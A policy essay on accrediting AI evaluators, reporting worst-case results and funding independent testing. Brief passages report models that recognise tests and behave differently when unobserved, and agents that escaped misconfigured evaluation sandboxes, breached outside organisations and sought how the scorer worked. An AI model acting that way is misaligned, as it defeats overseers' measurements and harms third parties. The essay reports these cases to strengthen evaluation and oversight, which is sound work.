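# Accredited Third-Party Testing and Worst-Case Reporting of AI Evaluation Results

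## What is proposed for AI evaluation results

Independent laboratories run the safety tests for many manufactured products, from building materials to body armour, after an outside body has checked that the laboratories are competent. Engineers commonly report results for bad conditions rather than typical ones, and they leave a margin between what the product withstood in testing and what it may face in use. AI evaluation has no such settled convention. A developer usually tests its own models, invites a few outside groups to test them too, and publishes a set of percentages. The proposal is to bring AI evaluation closer to engineering practice by having accredited third parties run the tests and by reporting worst-case results.

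### How an evaluation arrives at a number

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British government's AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, describes a clear example, the "capture the flag" challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the AI system has to get in and find it.

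The evaluator starts from a particular version of a model. A product name is not precise enough because developers update their models and companies that host a model may run it at reduced numerical precision or with a lower limit on text length, either of which can change what it can do. For this reason, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should cover only the version and conditions of use that the evaluator examined.

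The harness is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and limits attempts and computing. A language model alone only produces text. To hunt for a flag, it needs a harness that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. They rewrite prompts, add tools, train the model further on similar tasks or switch off its safeguards. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the most that a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

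Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks that are later scored. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the reported run.

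The scoring rule comes next, and it depends on the type of answer. A flag is either right or wrong, but an essay-length answer about laboratory technique needs to be marked by a human expert or by a second language model using the experts' marking scheme. If a model does the marking, the Network wants evaluators to check a sample of its marks against human ones.

The last step is to choose a summary number, and the same attempts can produce very different ones. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 challenges and captures each flag on three of its ten attempts. Its average success rate is 30 per cent. If the evaluator counts a challenge as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score is 100 per cent; if most attempts must succeed, it is zero. The Network tells evaluators to choose the summary that fits their purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or "worst-case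 statistics for risk assessment".

### What evaluators test for, and who they are

Capture the flag is a capability evaluation, which measures what a system can do. A propensity evaluation measures how a system tends to behave when nobody has asked it to misbehave, such as whether it lies about a failed task or takes actions outside its assignment. In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to get past the refusals and filters that a developer has added, and record how much effort this takes. A model with strong hacking skills and strong safeguards may be harder to misuse than a less skilled model with no safeguards.

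Weak elicitation makes a capability test understate what a model can do, whereas a propensity test can mislead because the model has recognised it as a test. In autumn 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

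Developers produce most of the evaluation results the public sees. They run evaluations in-house and summarise them in a "system card" published with a new model, often with little detail on how they reached the figures. A small group of outside organisations, mostly nonprofits, works alongside them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce among them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom and campaigns for outside verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

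Governments are the remaining source. The AI Security Institute has tested models since late 2023, in some cases before release, and its results can come from a few days of automated runs or several weeks of work by human experts. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme in July 2026 in which developers volunteer models for testing on unseen data. Its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are not closely related to the dangerous abilities that dominate the policy debate.

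### The two halves of the proposal

The proposal has two parts. First, an independent laboratory accredited for the tests in question should carry them out. Second, the report should give the worst result over a stated set of conditions, and keep a margin between that result and whatever the developer or regulator permits.

Accredited third-party testing and worst-case reporting can each be adopted without the other. A developer could publish worst-case figures from its own tests, and an accredited laboratory could report only an average. The testing requirement addresses bias and incompetence in the tester, while the reporting requirement addresses summaries that hide bad outcomes, which even an honest and skilled tester can produce.

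Outside testing has many advocates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a private market of auditors because companies should not be "grading their own homework" and governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the checking themselves. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite a German precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which was the beginning of the TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie want an equivalent for AI before a disaster happens. The precedent suggests that such an institution can be built, but it is less encouraging about how to test AI. By their own account, a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the boiler, and it is far from clear that anyone can yet do the same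 for a language model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise, but warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend.

Independence and competence also need separate checks. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, states that no AI company should own or govern its evaluators or make their pay depend on what they find. An evaluator could meet all of these terms and still be bad at testing, a risk that accreditation addresses.

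Worst-case reporting is raised more often as a criticism of current practice than as a detailed proposal. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's answers change with the channel through which users reach it and with its access to web search. It also observes that no regulator would accept a product safety test run once, in one setting, and reported as a single pass rate.

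An invented example shows what the engineering alternative looks like. A rope maker loads twenty samples until they break. The weakest gives way at 1,000 kilograms, and the maker rates the rope for 200. The worst case is the 1,000, and the margin is the factor of five between that and the rating. Average strength appears nowhere on the label. For an AI system that sorts medical records, the counterpart would be its lowest accuracy over a stated range of hospitals and record formats, with permitted use stopping well short of the point where errors do harm. (For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the worst result is the highest score, which changes the problem considerably.)

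### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

Writers on AI policy often use "testing", "inspection", "audit", "certification" and "accreditation" interchangeably. Testing means carrying out a set procedure on an item and recording what happens, as when a laboratory raises the pressure in a boiler until it leaks. Inspection means examining an item and judging, partly by professional skill, whether it meets requirements. An audit is a systematic check of records (such as a boiler maker's welding logs), practices or claims against fixed criteria. Certification is a written statement that a product, system or person meets a standard. Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition, after reviewing a laboratory's staff, methods and equipment, that the laboratory is competent to carry out named tests.

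*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes the same main distinction between tests, which generate evidence about what a model does, and audit, certification and accreditation, which check a claim, the person making it, or the assessor. These terms are often confused. The headline of GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), for example, refers to certification, but the scheme, announced for the third quarter of 2026, is an accreditation programme. It would list firms competent to test AI systems and would not vouch for any system.

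US bills and laws have added another term, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Kalkar and colleagues describe an IVO as a licensed body that reviews evidence, runs or supervises tests, and issues findings on whether a system meets set requirements. An IVO therefore combines testing, audit and something close to certification, and its licence serves the same purpose as accreditation. This combination is ambitious, given that the AI Security Institute thought the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

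### Why anyone looks to engineering

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) predates the current bills and pledges and explains the motive for them. Shoe makers bend their shoes repeatedly to see how the material weakens. Aircraft makers test materials for fatigue, flexibility, and response to changes in temperature and humidity. Buyers can rely on the results because the tests predict how the product will hold up. Apollo argued that AI evaluations could not be relied on in this way, although companies had already tied safety decisions to them and lawmakers might do the same.

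Apollo's most striking evidence came from Sclar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that small changes in the formatting of a prompt could move the accuracy of several open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. That figure was the top of a range and came from models that are now several generations old. Apollo also cited a milder example from Anthropic, where relabelling the options of a multiple-choice question from (A) to (1) could shift accuracy by about 5 points. Even rankings depended on the method. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test with one way of sampling answers and lost to it with another, and within days Microsoft published a prompting technique that narrowly beat Gemini's record.

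Apollo described three stages through which a field matures, using aviation as the model. In the nascent stage, at the start of the twentieth century, pioneers were mainly trying to get aeroplanes to fly reliably. During maturation, from about 1920 to 1950, the parties agreed informally on good practice, though not firmly enough to support comprehensive law. In the mature stage, after about 1960, regulators enforced detailed standards backed by statistical analysis. If AI evaluation were a mature field, evaluators could state how much of a system's possible input a test had covered and support claims such as a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 of a given bad outcome in normal use.

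By those criteria, AI evaluation in late 2026 is probably early in the middle stage. Government institutes have agreed on a guide to good practice for automated tests, but evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must contain. The aviation timeline is only an analogy, so it can't establish whether AI evaluation will reach the last stage or how long that would take.

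In the discussion under *We need a science of evals* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to the comparison, pointing out that aircraft are safe largely because engineers know the conditions they will meet and operate them only within those. A handful of variables such as temperature, pressure and speed covers most of what matters for aircraft, while people use language models in settings that differ in very many ways. The reply from Apollo's side accepted that aircraft are simpler but held that evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation and find out whether it is too great. Nobody in the exchange could settle the point, because it depends on how much a model's behaviour varies across settings that no one has tested.

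*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons for AI evaluation from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. First, measurements must track performance in real use. Drug regulators require staged trials and keep collecting reports of harm after approval, which is how they learned of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Second, measurements need repeated revision. Car safety began with driver error, moved to how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe later included pedestrians and cyclists. Third, institutions that can test at scale and enforce the results need funding. The US road safety agency, for example, forced recalls of millions of vehicles and tyres.

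These lessons concern whether a test measures anything that matters outside the test, rather than accreditation or worst cases. Weidinger and colleagues found that AI evaluation falls far short in this respect, with fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations by the end of 2023 taking account of how people interact with the system. The lesson about revision is slightly at odds with the proposal. Laboratories earn accreditation for named, stable methods, and in a field where the right thing to measure is still changing, stable methods may entrench the wrong one. Weidinger and colleagues also list ways generative AI differs from cars and drugs: developers design it for open-ended use, the same input can yield different outputs, and long relationships between users and chatbots create risks that change over time.

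A rope's rating of 200 kilograms is useful because the next rope off the line closely resembles the twenty that were tested to breaking, because a kilogram is the same in every laboratory, and because the maker knows roughly how people will load the rope. If any of these conditions fails, the rating is no longer useful. So for each part of the proposal, from accreditation to the safety margin, we need to establish which conditions the convention relies on in engineering and whether those conditions hold for AI.

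## How a testing laboratory is accredited, and what that would show about an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator seeking formal recognition of its competence would probably apply under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. The standard isn't specific to any industry, so in principle it could cover the testing of language models. IAS's *Testing Laboratories*, a guide from an American accreditation body, lists schemes under it for food, cannabis, medical devices and forensic samples.

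### From application to certificate

A laboratory that wants accreditation for measuring lead in drinking water begins by declaring a scope. Under the *Guideline for the Formulation of Scopes of Accreditation for Laboratories* (2010) from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, a scope combines the field of activity (here, testing), the product (drinking water) and the method. Measuring lead in soil, or lead in water by a different technique, would need a separate entry.

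The laboratory then sends its documents to the accreditation body, which reviews them and picks assessors who know that kind of testing. According to IAS, the assessors examine both how the laboratory manages its work and whether it can carry out the tests, and the laboratory has to correct any failings before the body decides whether to accredit it. Certification under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, deals mainly with how an organisation runs itself and does not check whether it can carry out the tests.

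The assessors would ask whether anyone who benefits from a favourable result can put pressure on the analysts. They would also check the analysts' training, the condition of the rooms and instruments, and how staff label and store samples. If the laboratory uses a published method, it has to verify that it can achieve the published performance. If it has devised its own method, it has to validate it by collecting evidence that the method is fit for its intended use. Its readings need metrological traceability, an unbroken chain of comparisons from the instrument to a recognised reference, such as a solution with a certified lead content. The laboratory also has to state the uncertainty of its readings. If it reports 8 micrograms of lead per litre of water, give or take 1, a customer can see that the water meets a limit of 10, but if the uncertainty were 4, the true level could be above the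 limit.

Where a suitable scheme exists, the laboratory also takes part in proficiency testing. A provider, whose own competence falls under a sister standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sends portions of the same water to perhaps 40 laboratories without telling them the answer. Each one reports a value x, and the provider commonly turns it into a score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the provider considers tolerable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores beyond 3 in either direction must find out what went wrong. If X is 8.0 and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 9.6 scores 3.2 and must investigate. The provider may know X from how it prepared the sample. If it doesn't, it can use the consensus of the participants' results.

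Laboratories must keep passing assessments to stay accredited. *Accreditation Process* (2026), the Singapore Accreditation Council's procedure for laboratories, provides for routine surveillance after accreditation, renewal assessments, and additional non-routine visits.

Accreditation bodies also check one another, by sending teams of experts to examine each other's work. Those that pass can sign an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations, so that an importer in one country can accept a test report from another. Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty*, counted 109 signatories, which together had accredited about 65,000 testing laboratories. The arrangement has since moved to a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, and SAC reports that it remains fully recognised under it.

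### What the certificate attests

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issued a certificate to a calibration laboratory of the company LGC. The certificate's central phrase is "technical competence for a defined scope". UKAS vouches for the laboratory's ability to do the listed work and for its quality management, as long as the laboratory keeps meeting the requirements.

UKAS does not vouch for what other people conclude from the results. The water laboratory can measure lead very well without knowing what lead does to children. Toxicologists worked that out, and regulators used their findings to set a limit. The laboratory's certificate is valuable because their work connected the measurement to the harm.

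For AI, that connection is mostly missing. If an accreditation body recognised an evaluator for capture-the-flag hacking tests, a client could trust that the evaluator ran the challenges as described and marked them correctly. The client would still not know whether a score of 60 per cent means that a criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's network. Kalkar and colleagues make the general point that skill in applying a method does not establish that the method can support the claims people want to base on it. They cite forensic science, where reviewers have done separate "scientific foundation reviews" of whether techniques for examining evidence have empirical support, and under what conditions.

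The validation requirement in ISO/IEC 17025 only partly closes this gap, because the evidence only has to support the use that the laboratory claims for the method. An evaluator could claim only that its procedure measures success on a specific set of 100 challenges with a specific harness, and could validate that easily. The accreditation would be proper, but most readers of the report would take it to mean more than that.

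Accreditation also doesn't establish that a laboratory is independent. A manufacturer's in-house laboratory can be accredited if it manages the pressures on its staff, so an AI developer could in principle seek accreditation for its own evaluation team.

### Could an AI evaluator meet the requirements today?

A scope for AI evaluation could be written now. One entry might cover measuring how often language-model agents solve capture-the-flag challenges, using a named procedure, harness and marking rule. Computer security provides a close precedent. IAS accredits laboratories for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The standard can therefore cover testing that depends on individual skill and open-ended search. But the accredited laboratories can work from published references such as the OWASP Top 10, a list of common weaknesses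 in web applications. AI evaluators have no agreed list of, for example, the ways a model might mislead its testers.

An evaluator can in principle be impartial, leaving aside who pays it and who gives it access. It can disclose its commercial ties and keep staff who own shares in a developer away from that developer's models. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find, following the US law that stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The ideological "monoculture" they describe is harder to address. Evaluators' and developers' staff overlap, know each other socially and tend to think about AI risk in similar ways. An assessor can inspect a list of shareholdings but has no comparable document that would show a shared outlook.

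An evaluator can set its own competence criteria for staff and keep records showing that each tester meets them, but it can't yet cite a recognised qualification. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that firms train AI auditors in-house because there are few practical courses, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates in AI assurance. The accreditation body also faces a shortage of qualified people, since it needs technical assessors who understand language-model testing well enough to challenge an evaluator's choices. The field is so small that many of these assessors would be the applicant's competitors, collaborators or former colleagues.

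#### Facilities

A chemistry laboratory's facility requirements exist largely to protect its results, for instance by keeping dust out of the samples. An AI evaluator's facility is a computing environment, usually one that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world. Several such environments failed in 2026. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The same month, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kalkar and colleagues cite a "rash" of breaches by AI agents as a reason for the new interest in outside verification.

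These incidents are a good reason to assess the test environment before anyone runs a capable agent in it. An assessor could ask for evidence that the isolation works, a record of the configuration before each run, and the name of the person with authority to stop the test. ISO/IEC 17025 also covers services that a laboratory buys in, so an evaluator could not pass responsibility for the environment to a contractor.

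The standard's requirements for facilities, however, are meant to keep conditions from spoiling the results, not to protect outsiders from the experiment. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow separate containment rules. In AI evaluation, the two aims overlap a good deal. If an agent uses an unplanned internet connection to look up the answers, its score is worthless even if nobody outside is harmed. METR concluded in August that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly seeking information on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

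Even so, an assessor who visits once a year won't catch a setting that somebody changes between visits, so the laboratory has to rely on its own checks during that time. A scheme limited to third parties would also leave out the environments that developers run themselves.

#### Methods, references and uncertainty

An evaluator can validate a method for a narrow claim. It could vary the wording of prompts, the harness and the number of attempts, and record how much the score changes. It could also test a model whose ability it already knows and check that the method measures that ability correctly. The wider claim, that the test predicts harm, needs evidence from outside the laboratory, and Kalkar and colleagues want dedicated validation institutions to produce it. Until those exist, they say, evaluators should disclose when no validated method is available for the question they are testing.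 Existing methods can be unreliable, and the UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves result in harm.

AI evaluators are further from achieving traceability. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermometer probe for very hot industrial settings. Heat damages such probes and makes their readings drift, so this one contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. When the metal melts, the system can correct its reading to that temperature. Hacking ability has no comparable physical reference. Where no physical unit applies, ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to trace its results to an agreed reference method instead, but evaluators would first have to agree on one. Until then, an evaluator could keep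 an unchanging copy of an old model and rerun it alongside every new test. A shift in the old model's score would reveal a change in the harness or the marking, but this check wouldn't show that either was right to begin with.

The standard's requirements on uncertainty are less strict for testing laboratories than for calibration laboratories. Klauenberg and colleagues explain that a testing laboratory has to identify what contributes to its uncertainty, then evaluate that uncertainty or at least estimate it. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 challenges drawn at random from a large pool. The standard error from the choice of challenges is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the score give the usual 95 per cent range, roughly 21 to 39 per cent. Now suppose the score also varies between reasonable harnesses, with a standard deviation of 8 points.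 Independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(4.6² + 8²), or about 9.2 points, and the range widens to roughly 12 to 48 per cent.

Any competent evaluator can do the first calculation. The second is feasible but takes extra experiments, which need time and computing. The shortfall from weak elicitation doesn't fit the scheme, because a "plus or minus" can't express an error of unknown size that goes in only one direction. The training problem also exists outside AI. Klauenberg and colleagues analysed a survey of technical assessors from European accreditation bodies. Those who assess testing laboratories rated their knowledge at between 1.5 and 1.7 out of 4 on the uncertainty topics they knew least about.

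#### Proficiency testing

A language model is in some ways an ideal item for a proficiency test, because every participant can receive an identical copy if the developer has released the model for download. Water samples, by contrast, degrade in the post. NIST runs its new testing programme in a sealed environment, and that approach could help keep the test material secret.

Models are not built to a known level of ability, so the provider would have to use the participants' consensus as the accepted value X. Suppose that nine evaluators report that a model solves about 30 per cent of a set of challenges, and a tenth, with better elicitation, reports 55 per cent. The tenth would be scored as the outlier, although for a dangerous ability its result is probably closest to the truth. A provider could avoid this by building a model with a planted weakness or hidden skill and scoring laboratories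 on whether they find it. This would be a real test, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose proficiency tests for individual evaluators, with some hidden in their ordinary work. Forensic laboratories have tried hidden tests, which guard against people being careful only when they know they are being watched. The tests would support a professional credential that holders had to renew periodically, and an organisation's designation would depend on its staff holding it. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for such a system exist yet.

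### The AI standards that already exist

Most of the AI certificates that companies advertise from accredited bodies refer to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation handles AI. BSI, the British standards company, announced in November 2025 that it was the first body UKAS had accredited to certify organisations against this standard (BSI, 2025). UKAS checks BSI, which checks how a client manages its AI work. An auditor may ask whether the client has a procedure for testing its models, but nobody in this chain has to test them, so the certificate is not a test result, although it is easy to mistake for one.

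ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It is therefore relevant to the competence of a BSI auditor, but not to whether a laboratory can measure a model's hacking ability.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), known as TS 42119-2, is the document that comes closest to laboratory work. It explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers start from the risks, choose tests that address them, and document the results in a set format. The document covers checks on data quality and model performance, and ways to measure how much a set of tests has covered. An evaluator could use it to organise its work and records. It leaves red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, to a companion document, 42119-7, and generative AI text systems to another, 42119-8.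 Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes 42119-8 as a proposal from Singapore focused on benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI.

The tests that dominate debate about advanced AI therefore have the least developed standards. The rules still allow accreditation for these tests, because ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own methods. But each evaluator would have to validate its methods from scratch, and assessors would have little to compare them with.

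### Whether accreditation would come too early

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent review of assessors' quality.

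Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and UKAS (2025) lists it among the firms in its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Stricter entry requirements would favour firms that already hold accreditations. Even so, she recommends accreditation only "where appropriate". Her argument is also sound regardless of her commercial interest, because companies are already hiring evaluators, and without a minimum standard the least demanding evaluator can offer the same label as the best.

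The UK government took the opposite view on timing in September 2025. It considered three ways of raising quality among firms that check AI systems: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms. It concluded that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from process certification or accreditation. Certifying a process could imply a consensus that does not exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. It could also be expensive and slow. Approval under the established scheme for certifying the security of computer products took an average of six months to a year. Few standards existed to support accreditation, and the firms' services were so varied that general requirements would be difficult to write.

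That last reason is weaker for laboratories than for the market as a whole. The roadmap covers more than 500 companies, many of which do not run tests. ISO/IEC 17025 already contains general requirements for laboratories, and accreditation bodies apply them to one method at a time, so a laboratory with one sound method does not have to wait for consultants to agree on their methods. The shortage of AI standards is a better reason for delay, and it has eased only slightly since.

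In the meantime, the government planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, with a professional certificate to follow. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, now leads the work on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute handle measurement.

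Kalkar and colleagues want designation to start now and become stricter in stages. At first, a public or independent body would check only what it can verify today, which is technical and subject expertise, conflicts of interest and documented quality management. A small evaluator could satisfy the last of these with detailed protocols and would not need a compliance department. Once validated methods existed, using them would become a condition too. Each designation would apply to a category of work, so a body qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not assume that it was qualified to assess hacking ability. The overseer would re-examine a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random and some because of complaints, and could order further testing at the evaluator's expense or withdraw the designation. (Several of the authors work for organisations in the evaluation business,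 so they have a stake in the outcome as well.)

The staged approach fits the evidence best, because evaluators can meet only some of the requirements. Its weakness is that the label could mislead customers. A first-stage designation would certify evaluators with competent staff and good records but unproven methods, and a customer who sees "designated" on a report may not ask which stage it refers to. Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing a statement of each evaluation's boundaries and limitations alongside it, which would help if people read it.

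In May, Singapore announced an accreditation programme for firms that test AI applications, run by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the programme is meant to help companies find outside testers who can uncover weaknesses in an AI product before it goes into use. It is a partial counterexample to the claim that no institutions exist to accredit evaluators. It covers tests of applications such as a hospital's chatbot, where the range of use is narrower and the customer can say what counts as a failure, but does not directly address tests of dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* lists introductions to potential customers among the benefits for accredited firms, so the foundation will be promoting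 the firms whose competence it vouches for.

### Whether a flexible scope solves the problem

Accreditation bodies introduced the flexible scope after other industries complained that accreditation would freeze testing in place, the same objection raised about AI evaluation. UKAS (2019) recounts that scopes were once fixed lists, which kept laboratories from responding promptly when customers wanted something new. Under rules from EA (2019), the association of European accreditation bodies, a laboratory can manage all or part of its own scope and add activities without a fresh evaluation each time. Swedac, the Swedish accreditation body, even lets laboratories add methods without prior notice and examines the changes afterwards (*Accreditation with flexible scope*).

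A flexible scope permits only limited changes. INAB's *Flexible scope of accreditation for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories*, the Irish policy, allows four kinds. A laboratory may extend the range of a measurement, add a new quantity to measure, apply a test to a new kind of material, or change its equipment so long as the underlying method stays the same. UKAS does not allow flexible scopes for any activity whose key components the laboratory has not already shown it can handle, such as a new analytical technique.

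Many changes in AI evaluation would fit within these limits. Testing a newly released model is like testing a new sample of a familiar material. An evaluator could probably add new capture-the-flag challenges of the same type, or raise the number of attempts, and tell the accreditation body later. This addresses the most common worry, that developers release models faster than assessors can visit.

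Other changes would fall outside a flexible scope. An evaluator accredited for testing single agents would have to apply for an extension in the ordinary way if it wanted to test hundreds of agents working together, or to look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, because either would involve a new technique. UKAS asks for the paperwork for a flexible-scope application at least three months before the planned assessment, which gives a rough idea of how long an extension might take. Such changes matter most in a young field, because they happen when evaluators discover that they have been measuring the wrong thing.

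UKAS considers how mature the market is before it grants a flexible scope. It may start an unfamiliar applicant on a fixed scope, then review several examples of how the laboratory handles change. The first AI evaluators to apply would therefore probably have to name their methods precisely. If researchers later showed that one of those methods was misleading, the evaluator could keep issuing accredited results with it until somebody removed it from the scope.

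## Who selects, pays and admits the evaluator

A laboratory can have skilled staff, good instruments and a valid accreditation certificate and still favour its client. Suppose a factory owner hires one to test the smoke from the factory's chimneys. Without forging a reading, the laboratory can visit on the day the owner suggests, when the furnace is running at low output, test only the chimney named in the contract, and round a doubtful figure down. It has an incentive to do so because the owner chose it, pays it, wrote the contract, controls access to the site and can hire another laboratory next year.

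People in finance call this arrangement "issuer pays", because the company that issues a security also pays for its credit rating. Kalkar and colleagues recount how it failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks wanted the top rating, AAA, for securities backed by risky mortgages, and a bank that one agency turned down could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed. The agencies' government designation did not remove their incentive to be lenient.

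Other work for the same client can have a similar effect. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. A narrow scope can make an audit useless even if the auditor is strict. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

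These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often client-paid auditors go wrong or whether a different arrangement would do better. The best evidence on those questions comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

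The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set in advance.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random 20 per cent of the readings and measured again, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also took independent readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the readings showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the values the auditors reported were just below the limit.

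Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

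### How much of this would work for AI

Central payment would carry over easily to AI evaluation, because a fund can pay a fixed fee without anyone knowing the correct result. Random assignment doesn't require a known result either, but it does require several evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat's auditors all took standard measurements and were largely interchangeable. If only three organisations can competently test, for example, whether a model helps with biological weapons, random assignment offers a much narrower range of possible evaluators, though it would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient one.

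Back-checks are harder to copy because they need something that can be measured again. In Gujarat, a second team could go back to the same chimney and remeasure the particulates. Part of an AI evaluation can be checked in a similar way if the evaluator keeps the exact model version, the harness and the transcripts. A second team can then rerun the tests and mark the answers again, which would expose invented or carelessly marked scores. But it would struggle to show that the first team had made too little effort to draw out a dangerous skill, or had been wrong to call the remaining risk acceptable. A lenient evaluator would probably be most lenient in those judgements, since nobody could easily catch it there.

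The accuracy bonus is the part least suited to AI evaluation. The nearest AI equivalent to a trusted back-check would be another evaluator's score, and a bonus for matching it would encourage evaluators to copy each other's weaknesses. A fund could instead pay the bonus for finding planted flaws, as in a proficiency test. Paying for every flaw found in a real model would bias evaluators toward reporting too many flaws, and Kalkar and colleagues rule it out.

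Duflo and her co-authors introduced the changes as a package, so their results don't show what random assignment and central payment would have achieved alone. If auditors became honest mainly because they feared a back-check, an AI scheme that copied only random assignment and central payment would work less well. The plants' cleanup also depended on a regulator that read the reports and could punish the plants. A truthful report about a language model may change very little if its only reader with any power is the company that trained the model.

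### Present arrangements

AI evaluation in 2026 resembles the old system in Gujarat, except that most developers do not have to hire an auditor. An outside evaluation usually happens because the developer has agreed to it or commissioned it. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

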